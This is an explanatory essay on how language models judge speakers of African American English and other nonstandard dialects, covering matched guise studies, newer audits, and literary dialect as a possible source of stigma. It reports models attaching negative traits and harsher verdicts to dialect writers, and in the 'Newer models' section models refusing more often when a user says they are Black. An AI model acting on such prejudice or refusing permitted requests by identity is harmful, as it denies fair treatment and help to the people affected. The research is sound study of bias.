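# Tracing prejudice against nonstandard dialects to the text language models are trained on

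## Dialects, stigma and the text language models learn from

Dialect prejudice is a negative judgment of a person based only on their dialect. Both people and large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show it. A message in African American English (AAE), the variety of English that many African Americans speak, might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream." The same message in Standardized American English (SAE), the variety that American schools, publishers and officials treat as the norm, would begin "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream."

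Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models texts in both varieties and compared what the models predicted about the writers. The adjectives that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, associated most strongly with AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". For the much larger GPT-4, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". These prompts did not mention race, and when the researchers did name African Americans, GPT-4 produced "intelligent" and "brilliant". Bias is called covert when dialect alone triggers it and overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names the group or the dialect.

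A language model gets most of its abilities from a very large collection of text, so its prejudice against nonstandard dialects may also come from that text. Identifying which text is responsible is harder, and understanding why requires some linguistics and a little machine learning.

### What makes a dialect rule-governed

Dialects develop when geographic or social barriers separate people who share a language (Rickford, 1997, *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*). A nonstandard dialect is one that schools, publishers and officials do not treat as the norm. African American English (AAE) is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language (AAL) and, mostly in the press, Ebonics. Not all African Americans speak it, and those who do use it more in casual talk than in sermons or writing.

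Linguists call such dialects rule-governed because their speakers, mostly without noticing, follow consistent patterns that allow some sentences and exclude others. For example, "He runnin" means that he is running now, while "He be runnin", with habitual "be", means that he usually is. SAE speakers need an adverb to express this difference. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on African American English, part of a reference work on pidgin and creole languages, gives the sentence "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is acceptable in AAE because pools are usually there, in one church after another. The same sentence about a single pool is not acceptable, because a pool stays in place, so its being there is not a recurring event.

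*Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language* (Pullum, 1997) sets out equally definite rules for leaving out the copula (the linking verb "is" or "are"). A speaker can omit the verb only if it is in the present tense, unstressed, not negated and not habitual. So "he good" is fine, but "Couldn't nobody say what color he is" must keep its final "is", because a verb at the end of a phrase carries stress. Someone who dropped words carelessly would drop that one too. Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have similar rules.

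In negative concord, several negative words express one negation, so "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems." Critics have long called this illogical, but Pullum points out that Italian does the same. The Italian for "Ain't nobody called" translates word for word as "not has telephoned no one."

Research on language models also often discusses "ain't", the missing -s in "when he come down here", and "done" for a completed action, as in "I done lost my wallet." Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including habitual "be", the absent copula and "ain't". Each feature alone brought out the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others.

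### Stigma and the standard

Stigma is social discredit attached to a trait and, through it, to the people who have it. The stigma attached to AAE became very visible in December 1996, after the school board of Oakland, California, recognized the dialect as the primary language of its African American students. Rickford collected some of the reactions posted online, including "lazy English", "bastardized English" and "fractured slang". Within weeks, linguists replied with the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which affirmed that AAE is systematic "like all natural speech varieties" and that labels such as "lazy" and "broken English" are incorrect and demeaning.

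Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, note that listeners may assume someone who says "ain't" is uneducated, and may take a double negative as a sign that the speaker cannot think precisely. These reactions reflect what linguists call standard language ideology, which Lippi-Green defines as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language" and which schools, the media and the courts promote. Curzan and colleagues add that this ideal draws mainly on the speech of the upper middle class and is modeled on written language. The connection to written language matters for language models because they learn from writing.

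A dialect becomes the standard because its speakers already have social standing, not because of anything in its grammar. Institutions adopt it, dictionaries and teachers then set its forms, and command of it becomes a qualification for good jobs. A variety can also lose prestige. Curzan and colleagues compare a 1940 film in which Katharine Hepburn uses a Northeastern way of speaking to play an heiress with a 1954 film in which Marlon Brando uses one to play a dockworker.

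The question about language models extends beyond AAE, because every standard leaves out other varieties. The clearest parallel comes from Germany, where more than 40 percent of people speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German version. All ten models they tested linked the dialect writers to negative adjectives. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with being unfriendly. An explanation based only on American racism would not account for these results.

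*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) examines the same question in Egypt, where Cairene Arabic is seen as educated and the Sa'idi Arabic of the south as rural and backward. The question also arises for Appalachian English, Scots, and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language that tens of millions of Nigerians use. Nigerian Pidgin also turns up in searches for AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used software to pick out AAE documents from a web corpus. One of the song lyrics they print from the results contains the words "You go dey hear", which is Pidgin grammar, not AAE.

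### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in real text get higher probabilities.

The measure of how badly the model predicts is the loss. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, which follows AAE and other dialects through the stages of building a model, uses the standard definition, the average next-token cross-entropy. For a text *x* with *n* tokens to predict, and parameters *θ*, it comes to

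$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. If that probability was one half, the position adds 0.69 to the sum; if it was one in a hundred, the position adds 4.6. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Each training step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction, and the loss falls.

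Prejudice could enter by this route without anyone intending it. If, in many stories, a line of dialect speech comes just before a remark that the speaker was ignorant, giving "ignorant" a higher probability after dialect lowers the model's loss, so gradient descent adjusts the parameters in that direction. Tracing the prejudice from the finished model back to those stories is much harder than explaining how it could arise. Every document changes the same parameters, the changes accumulate over billions of documents, and ordinary training keeps no record of which document contributed what.

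The collection of text a language model is first trained on is its pretraining corpus. It consists of identifiable parts called sources, such as one website, the discussion forum Reddit, song lyrics or digitized books. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then apply filters. A filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) that determines which documents stay. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built in 2019, uses a simple block list that removes any page that contains a listed word. Other filters score pages for educational value or for resemblance to Wikipedia.

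Anyone can inspect corpora that their builders have published. Deas and colleagues examined twelve, and found AAE scarce in all of them. The five that matter most for tracing prejudice are these:

| Corpus | Documents | Share from Common Crawl | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 100% | T5 |
| The Pile | 140 million | 3% | GPT-Neo, GPT-J |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 88% | OpenLlama |
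| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 78% | OLMo (first version) |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 100% | none listed |

The figures are from Deas and colleagues, who could count only the parts of The Pile and RedPajama that are free of copyright claims.

With OLMo and Dolma, a researcher can search the text that the model learned from, compute gradients for single documents, or remove a source and train again. Outsiders can do none of this with the models behind the leading commercial chatbots, because their makers publish neither the corpus nor the parameters. Outside researchers can question such a model and measure its prejudice, but they can't trace the prejudice to the training text. Anyone can download the parameters of models such as Meta's Llama, but Meta does not publish the training text. Direct evidence about the origins of prejudice therefore comes mostly from models that are smaller or older than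 the ones people use every day, and researchers have to infer whether it applies to the models in everyday use.

After pretraining, developers also train a model on instructions, human preferences between answers, and rewards, partly to discourage racist and sexist text. This post-training can hide or change a prejudice the model already has, and may add new ones, so a chatbot's answers don't reliably show which prejudices came from its pretraining text.

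### Comprehension, production and prejudice

The term "dialect bias" often covers three different failings: a model may understand a dialect poorly, write it badly, or judge its speakers harshly. Only the last is prejudice. A single reply can show all three, which is probably one reason people confuse them. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which native speakers of several varieties reviewed chatbot answers. They rated answers to nonstandard varieties 10 percent worse on comprehension than answers to standard ones, and 22 percent worse on demeaning content.

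Comprehension is the easiest to test because there are right answers. Yang gave recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, in matched AAE and SAE versions, with about 300 for each condition. Every model family did worse on the AAE versions. This is unfair to people who write in AAE, who get worse help with the same question, but a wrong answer to a math problem contains no opinion about the person who asked it.

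Language models can reproduce a dialect inaccurately when they write in it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write interviews in the voice of African American speakers and compared them with transcripts of real interviews. The real speakers used "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Google's Gemma 2 used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. The invented life stories also repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs and basketball as a way out. These stereotypes are harmful, but they are evidence of overt bias, because the interview prompt named the speaker's race and did not mention dialect. When the prompt asked for tweets in AAE without mentioning race, the topics were generally unremarkable.

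A model that is good at spotting features of African American English (AAE) may still rarely use them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) had models spot five AAE features in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews, then write the next turn of each conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was by far the best at spotting the features when it reasoned step by step before answering, scoring 0.91 out of 1. In that same mode, it wrote the least AAE. Only 5 percent of its turns contained any of the features, compared with 14 percent of the human speakers' turns. The human figure is based on only 100 turns, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and spotting a feature is a narrower skill than understanding what someone means. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute all of models' difficulties with AAE to not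 knowing the dialect.

A test for prejudice has to elicit judgments of the writer while holding the content constant. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair expressing the same intent in AAE and in SAE. The models rated the AAE tweets as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. Poor comprehension might explain part of this, since a model that cannot follow a tweet could reasonably rate it as incoherent, but it is a much weaker explanation for the higher aggression ratings.

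The distinction also matters for remedies. Adding AAE text to a training corpus might well improve a model's comprehension of the dialect but leave its bias against AAE speakers unchanged, or worsen that bias if the added text demeans them.

Researchers have not yet settled whether the prejudice can be traced to identifiable training text, such as old fiction, web parody or forums, and whether choosing different text would reduce it. One view is that models learn the prejudice from writing that mocks dialect speakers or gives their speech to fools and criminals. Another is that filters and choices of source discard much of what dialect speakers write themselves and leave a distorted sample. A third is that the prejudice has no single source but is present in small amounts throughout ordinary text and at every stage of training, so removing any one part would change little.

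## How prejudice against dialect speakers is measured in language models

People who look down on a dialect may not admit it, or even know it, so researchers usually measure the attitude indirectly. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues in Montreal recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in French and in English. Listeners, who thought every recording came from a different person, rated the speakers on traits such as intelligence. Because the speaker and the message stayed the same, a difference between a speaker's two ratings reflected the listeners' attitude to the language. The method became known as the matched guise technique, where a "guise" is the language or dialect a speaker uses for a recording.

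Others later applied it to AAE and SAE. Hofmann and colleagues review experiments in which listeners recognized AAE speakers as Black more often than expected by chance, and attached racial stereotypes to them. In one, listeners judged a Black speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE rather than SAE.

### From recordings to word probabilities

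Hofmann and colleagues devised matched guise probing, which replaces the listener with a language model and the recordings with written text. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation, and a second set of 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets that are not translations of each other. The translated pairs isolate the effect of dialect, while the unpaired tweets keep the differences in topic that accompany dialect in real life.

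Each tweet goes into a prompt such as: A person who says "..." tends to be. The researchers then read off the probability that the model gives to a trait word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", as the next token. The model does not have to write anything. If *t* is the tweet, *v*(*t*) the prompt that contains it, *x* the trait word and *θ* the model's parameters, this probability is *p*(*x* | *v*(*t*); *θ*). For *n* translated pairs, the association between the word and AAE is

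$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(x\mid v(a_i);\theta)-\log p(x\mid v(s_i);\theta)\Big]$$

where *a* is the AAE tweet in pair *i* and *s* is its SAE translation. Subtracting one log from the other gives the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. A positive score means that the word is more probable after AAE, and a negative score means that it is more probable after SAE. For unpaired tweets, the researchers first add up the probabilities across all the AAE tweets and all the SAE tweets, then take the log of the ratio between the two sums.

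Here is the calculation for the word "lazy" with three pairs of tweets. The probabilities are invented.

| Pair | Probability of "lazy" after AAE | Probability of "lazy" after SAE | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.9 | −0.105 |

The logs average 0.161, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.17. So "lazy" is typically about 17 percent more probable after the AAE version, although in one pair it is less probable. The word's overall frequency doesn't change the ratio, because it affects the numerator and denominator equally.

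Lists of adjectives are easy to misread without knowing that the score measures relative change. In the example, "lazy" is clearly associated with AAE, yet its probability never rises above 3 in 1,000. Hofmann and colleagues list "dirty" and "stupid" as GPT-2's strongest associations with AAE, meaning that the probabilities of those words increase most, proportionally, when AAE replaces SAE. GPT-2 may still rarely predict either word.

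Small changes in a prompt can shift a model's predictions unpredictably, so the researchers averaged the results from nine wordings. To measure the strength of the whole stereotype as one number, they took the average score of the adjectives that Americans applied to African Americans in a 1933 survey and subtracted the average score of all the other adjectives on the list. On the translated tweets, GPT-2 and two other early models, RoBERTa and T5, had an average stereotype strength of 0.097. This means that switching to AAE consistently raised the stereotypical adjectives more than the rest, but only by about 10 percent on average.

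### What the founding study found

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* appeared in *Nature* in August 2024. The study covered 12 versions of five models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. Another study repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues compared each set of human choices with the models' rankings of the adjectives for African American English (AAE). The agreement score is 1 if a model's top five words match the human top five in the same order. Random rankings average 0.162.

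| Model | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.324 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa | 0.329 | 0.268 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| T5 | 0.376 | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.466 | 0.297 | 0.272 | 0.230 |

All four models agree most with the stereotypes recorded in 1933, and none agrees with those from 2012 significantly more than chance. GPT-4 is left out because OpenAI's interface did not give the probabilities of all the adjectives.

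The table can't establish that the models learned the prejudice from text written in the 1930s. The human lists for 1933 and 1951 contain the same five words (lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid), so the lower scores for 1951 come entirely from the order, which puts "musical" first. The models also tended to associate less favorable adjectives more strongly with AAE, with a correlation of −0.64. The 1933 list is the least favorable of the four human lists, so a model that had simply learned to connect AAE with unpleasant words would probably match it best, regardless of when its training text was written.

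The researchers then used the same tweets to test the models' decisions in criminal cases. Each prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a tweet as the person's only statement. The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after correcting for how probable each word was without the tweet. "Convicted" came out higher in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in SAE. In a second test, the prompt said the person had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7 percent of AAE cases and 22.8 percent of SAE cases.

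Individual models varied a lot around those averages. GPT-4 convicted 49.8 percent of AAE writers and 35.3 percent of SAE writers, a much wider gap than the average. The largest GPT-2 showed no difference in convictions, and the smaller RoBERTa and one of the smaller versions of T5 sentenced SAE writers to death more often than AAE writers.

For employment, the researchers scored 84 occupations the same way as the adjectives. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations most strongly associated with AAE, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. Across models, the more strongly an occupation was associated with AAE, the lower its prestige tended to be in a national survey, though the association explained only about 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

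The usual remedies for racial bias, larger models and training on human preferences, did not reduce covert prejudice against AAE speakers. Larger models were better at predicting AAE text and showed less overt prejudice, but they had more covert prejudice. To test the effect of training on human preferences, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. GPT-3's top words for African Americans were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". But on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words for AAE speakers averaged −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which is not a significant difference. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that developers filter and train against the racism they recognize but don't look for covert prejudice, so models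 still learn it from the training text.

### Is the prejudice specific to AAE?

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 are biased against every dialect, or against anything that departs from standard English. If they were, there would be little point in looking for text that demeans AAE speakers in particular.

To test whether any dialect would evoke the stereotypes, the researchers paired 226 short stories in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English with their SAE originals. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, the last too small to distinguish from zero. They also compared "finna", an AAE word for something about to happen, with "fixin to", its counterpart in other Southern dialects. Stereotype strength was 0.070 for "finna" and 0.033 for "fixin to".

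To test whether any deviation from SAE would have the same effect as AAE, researchers damaged SAE tweets by randomly adding, deleting and swapping letters and words. The damaged tweets scored 0.048, about half as much as AAE, although they were much harder for the models to predict. An invented error that isn't part of AAE, "he am going", had no effect. If the models simply penalized unpredictable text, the damaged tweets should have scored highest.

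Hofmann and colleagues reject both explanations. Their results show that AAE brings out more of the stereotype than other dialects or random errors do, but Appalachian English and damaged text each produced about half the effect, which also needs explaining. Part of this comes from overlap with AAE, since Appalachian English also uses "ain't" and random deletion sometimes turns "feeling" into "feelin" or removes an "is". The models also differ more than the averages suggest. RoBERTa reacted almost as strongly to Indian English (0.046) as to AAE (0.053), and T5's reaction to the AAE stories was not statistically significant.

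The study of German dialects by Bui and colleagues in 2025 makes a general prejudice against dialects more plausible. It had ten models choose adjectives and match people to situations, such as who should be hired for work that needs little education. According to DW's *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025), models including GPT-5 mini described dialect speakers as uneducated, as farm workers and as needing anger management. Models also associate AAE speakers with roughly the same traits, being uneducated and bad-tempered. Most likely, models have both a broad prejudice against nonstandard speech and an extra one against AAE, and the two need not come from the same text.

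In their 2026 paper *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, Abdullah and Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, set out to separate the effects of race and prestige. Comparing AAE with SAE can't do this, because the two differ both in prestige and in the race of most of their speakers. The researchers therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Speakers of both are mostly Black, but only the standard variety has official prestige. If the models reacted only to race, they should treat the two Nigerian varieties alike, and if they reacted to prestige, they should treat Pidgin worse.

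Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbor and a roommate. They measured the probabilities the models gave to words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "corrupt", and collected more than half a million scores. The models did associate different varieties with different stereotypes, but this finding alone is compatible with either explanation. Nigerian Standard English can also look much like British English on the page, so a model might treat its writers well only because it hasn't identified them as Nigerian.

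### Newer models, and the effect of naming the group

The newest model in the founding study was GPT-4, so the study can't show whether later training has solved the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in an AAE and an SAE version, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the speaker was educated. The figures below are the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for SAE, averaged across the models.

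| Question | Gap in "yes" answers | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The gap for intelligence is smaller than the gap for professionalism, but it is stronger evidence of prejudice because grammar doesn't show how intelligent a writer is. "Professional" partly means following the standard, so a model could correctly label dialect writing less professional by social convention, without any prejudice against the writer. The gap for hireability matters most in practice.

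Törnberg also ran a test in which the texts were identical except for a person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by about 3 percentage points. So the pattern from 2024 persists in newer models, which respond favorably to an open sign of race but unfavorably to the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers are correcting the bias that auditors can see most easily. If so, a model that heavily penalizes AAE could pass an audit that uses only names.

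The side-by-side study by Kondapally and colleagues seems to contradict this. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first one at a time and then with the AAE and SAE versions together. The gaps between AAE and SAE ratings generally widened when the two versions were presented together, and widened further when the prompt stated which tweet was in AAE. In 2024, by contrast, naming the group had produced more positive stereotypes.

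However, the overt prompts in the 2024 study described a person as Black or white and included no dialect text, while those in the 2026 study added the label "AAVE" to a tweet that was already in AAE. Training that teaches a model to speak well of Black people may not change how it responds to the label of a stigmatized dialect, and the label may draw attention to features that the model would otherwise have weighed less. Both results can be right, and the term "overt bias" is too broad to use for predicting which one a given prompt will produce.

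The comparison may also account for some of the increase. Lambert's listeners did not know that they were hearing the same person twice, which kept them from working out what the experiment was about. A model that sees two tweets with the same meaning has little to rate except the dialect. The result still matters because an employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for a comparison, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase unless the prompt named the dialect.

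Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found another difference between stating an identity and signaling it. They gave two open-weight models more than 2,000 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, and almost never when the request was in AAE. On sensitive topics, however, their answers to dialect users were more negative in tone. Refusal is not itself a measure of prejudice, so this is only indirect evidence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) also provides only indirect evidence. It found that six models preferred to continue AAE text in SAE. This preference might come from the same training text as the prejudice, but it is a different behavior and needs its own test.

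### Do the matched texts really match?

In Hofmann and colleagues' example, the AAE tweet has "cus" and "feelin" where its SAE translation, written by a paid online worker, has "because" and "feeling". White Americans also write "cus" when they are being casual, so the AAE tweet is less formal than the translation as well as more dialectal. Some of the measured prejudice could therefore be a reaction to casual writing.

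Comparing the translated pairs with the unpaired tweets helps to estimate how much formality affects the results. People actually posted both groups of unpaired tweets, so the groups should differ less in formality than the translated pairs do. The models' agreement with the 1933 stereotypes fell from 0.383 on the translated pairs to 0.284 on the unpaired tweets, and the gap in convictions fell from 8.5 percentage points to 2.7. One would expect both decreases if formality inflated the results for the translated pairs. But the gap in death sentences rose from 3.0 points to 8.5, and the unpaired tweets also differ in topic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formality.

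The tests of single features are more convincing. "She finna help" and "she's gonna help" are both casual, but "finna" still brought out the stereotypes. Of the eight features, habitual "be" had the strongest effect (0.111), in pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", and the missing -s in "she sing" had the weakest (0.013). Casualness alone doesn't obviously explain why habitual "be" had eight times the effect of a missing -s. Formality doesn't create the prejudice, though it probably exaggerates it in some tests.

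The AAE tweets are also an unusual sample of the dialect. Researchers collected them with a statistical model, and the translated set keeps only those that the model classed as AAE with 99.9 percent confidence. That favors tweets with many distinctive features, which can strengthen the measured prejudice. When Hofmann and colleagues inserted AAE features into ordinary sentences, stereotype strength was 0.029 for sentences with one feature and 0.069 for those with at least three. Someone who writes mostly in SAE and occasionally drops an "is" would probably face less prejudice than the headline figures imply.

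Texts that researchers write themselves are easier to control but can turn into caricature. Törnberg's 35 pairs apply a list of AAE features systematically, which few real writers do. The AAE request in Haq and Saldías's experiment began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and they acknowledge that such prompts may not reflect how native speakers write. If a model learned some of its prejudice from parody, text that resembles parody may bring out more of it than real AAE would. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, avoided this problem by using text from native speakers of ten varieties of English, and the replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still contained stereotyping. Using real text meant giving up exactly matched content.

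Testing models with speech avoids the problems of spelling, but voices still differ. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in interviews and tests. American and British speakers got higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

### Do word probabilities predict decisions?

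A model could associate African American English with "lazy" and still treat applicants equally when asked to choose between them. The mock trials in the founding study don't rule this out, because they also compare the probabilities of single words. In these trials, the model judges a defendant from one tweet unrelated to the case, such as one about bad dreams. A model given real evidence might give the dialect much less weight.

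The adjectives a model associates with AAE do not always predict its decisions about AAE speakers. Of the four models in the agreement table, GPT-3.5 matched the 1933 stereotypes best, and it had one of the widest gaps in conviction rates in the study, convicting 52.5 percent of AAE writers and 34.5 percent of SAE writers. But it was also the only one of the four in which the link between AAE and less prestigious jobs was not statistically significant, partly because it associated AAE so strongly with music and entertainment.

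Prejudice against dialect speakers does reach the text that models write, although the size of a word association is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a decision. In Törnberg's 2026 study, models gave explicit answers that were worse for AAE on every question in the table above. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) examined five high-stakes uses of language models and found that signs of identity in a user's writing affected the answers. Abdullah is more reassuring about outputs in Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), an interview with both researchers, arguing that covert bias is present in the probabilities and not in the text a model finally produces, so ordinary tests of outputs will miss it.

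Probabilities still have practical advantages over ratings for tracing prejudice to its source. They work on a model that has only been pretrained, which often can't follow an instruction to rate someone from 1 to 5, so researchers can use them to detect prejudice before post-training hides or changes it. Probabilities also vary continuously. If removing a website from the corpus lowered the probability of "lazy" after AAE by a tenth, the log ratio would show the change, while a yes-or-no answer might stay the same.

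## First view: the stigma comes from mocking and demeaning portrayals

On one view, models learn the prejudice from writing that makes fun of dialect speakers. For centuries, novelists and playwrights gave nonstandard speech to servants, clowns and criminals, and people writing on websites later did the same.

This view needs no special mechanism, since a model that learns to predict the next word will pick up any regular pairing of words. It explains why particular features, such as habitual "be", bring out the stereotypes more than random typing errors do. It could also explain why the prejudice extends to other dialects but is stronger against African American English (AAE). Writers have mocked rural and working-class speech too, but mocking Black speech was the basis of a form of theater, blackface minstrelsy. Bucholtz and Lopez (2011) explain in *Performing blackness, forming whiteness*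 that white performers darkened their faces with burnt cork and played comic Black southerners, mostly for white working-class men in northern American cities.

This view is correct only if demeaning portrayals are common in text that contains dialect, enough of them reach the training corpora, and they are the source of a model's prejudice. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before it.

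### Dialect in print

Literary dialect is the written imitation of nonstandard speech. Authors can suggest such speech with grammar or vocabulary, but the most visible method is altered spelling, such as "dat" for "that". Eye dialect respells words without changing their pronunciation, as in "wuz" for "was" and "sez" for "says", so its main effect is to make the speaker look uneducated.

Brown (2016), in *Voicing Imperial Subjects in British Literature*, collected the dialect speech of characters of African, Indian and Chinese descent from 126 novels, plays and story collections that 116 British authors published between 1768 and 1929. Brown found likely works through earlier scholarship and by searching for words such as "Negro" and "Chinese", then looked through them for dialect and labeled 222 features. Searching instead for typical dialect words such as "massa" (master) would have made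 those words look common.

| Characters | Texts | Words of dialect speech |
|---|---|---|
| African descent | 60 | 26,541 |
| Indian | 37 | 16,639 |
| Chinese | 39 | 7,971 |
| Total | 136 | 51,151 |

Many of these characters are servants, cooks or shopkeepers with few lines. *The Padlock*, the earliest work in the corpus, is a comic play from 1768. Its Black servant, Mungo, became so famous that cartoonists used him in political satire.

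*de black spot on de domino*, a later account of the same corpus, covers the characters of African descent. Writers marked these characters' speech heavily, with about 381 nonstandard features per 1,000 words. The most widespread feature was "t" or "d" in place of "th". The next was forms of address, 57 percent of which were "massa". The most common dialect word in this version of Black speech therefore identifies the speaker as a servant or slave. The characters also often referred to themselves by name or race instead of as "I", and 36 percent of those phrases included "poor".

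Sympathetic authors used the same conventions. Mariana Starke's play *The Sword of Peace* (1788) has an antislavery subplot in which a servant buys the freedom of an enslaved man, Caesar, and calls him an equal. Caesar replies, "I must call you Massa," which still links Black speech with willing service.

Some writers stated outright what they thought the features revealed. In 1863, a contributor to *The Atlantic Monthly* writing about Haiti claimed that Black speakers used "me" as a subject because they sensed they were meant to be property. An English grammar from 1883 attributed leaving out "is", as in "Sun bright", to Black and Chinese speakers and compared it to the prattle of children. Passages like these may influence a language model more than the dialogue does, because they put the dialect feature and the judgment next to each other.

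Characters in all three groups left out "is" about equally often. British authors seem to have used this as a general sign of a nonstandard speaker, and to have used "massa" and "dat" to show that the speaker was Black. This resembles the pattern in language models, which appear to have a broad prejudice against nonstandard speech and an additional one against AAE.

The corpus can't show how common demeaning portrayals were in fiction as a whole, because Brown chose only works that contained characters of this kind. It also leaves out most American authors, who wrote much of the best-known dialect fiction.

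### How a way of speaking comes to signal a type of person

Readers recognize "dat" as the speech of a comic servant only if they already associate the two. Linguists use the term "enregisterment", taken mainly from the anthropologist Asif Agha, for the process by which speech features come to signal a type of person.

Enregisterment starts when people notice a difference in speech and comment on it. Paulsen (2022), in *The emergence of American English as a discursive variety*, gives the example of someone remarking that "jolly" sounds posh. If enough people make the same remark, or act it out in jokes and plays, the connection becomes common knowledge. A writer can then use the word without explanation, and readers will know what kind of person is speaking.

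The resulting convention doesn't have to match how anyone really talks. In Brown's corpus, Black characters say "v" for "w" in works published between 1788 and 1836, and never afterwards. As *de black spot on de domino* points out, Shakespeare had given the same feature to a French doctor, and a novelist gave it to a German officer in 1912. A model that learned about Black speech from these works would learn some features that authors had borrowed from other stock characters.

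Paulsen traced enregisterment in nineteenth-century American newspapers, using two databases with nearly 78 million articles. She searched for respellings such as "noospaper", "dawnce" and "fellah", and for pairs of words such as "pants" and "trousers", then read the articles to see what kinds of people the writers connected with each form. In an 1882 article, a reader asks an Arizona newspaper what the American language is. The editor replies that it is English with the "H's" in their proper places, a joke about British speakers who drop them.

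Paulsen concludes that newspapers helped define American English by contrasting it with British English, with speech that seemed inauthentic, and with the speech of particular regions and social groups. The study mainly covers forms that distinguish American from British speech, so it is better evidence of how newspapers linked ways of speaking to types of people than of how they portrayed Black speakers.

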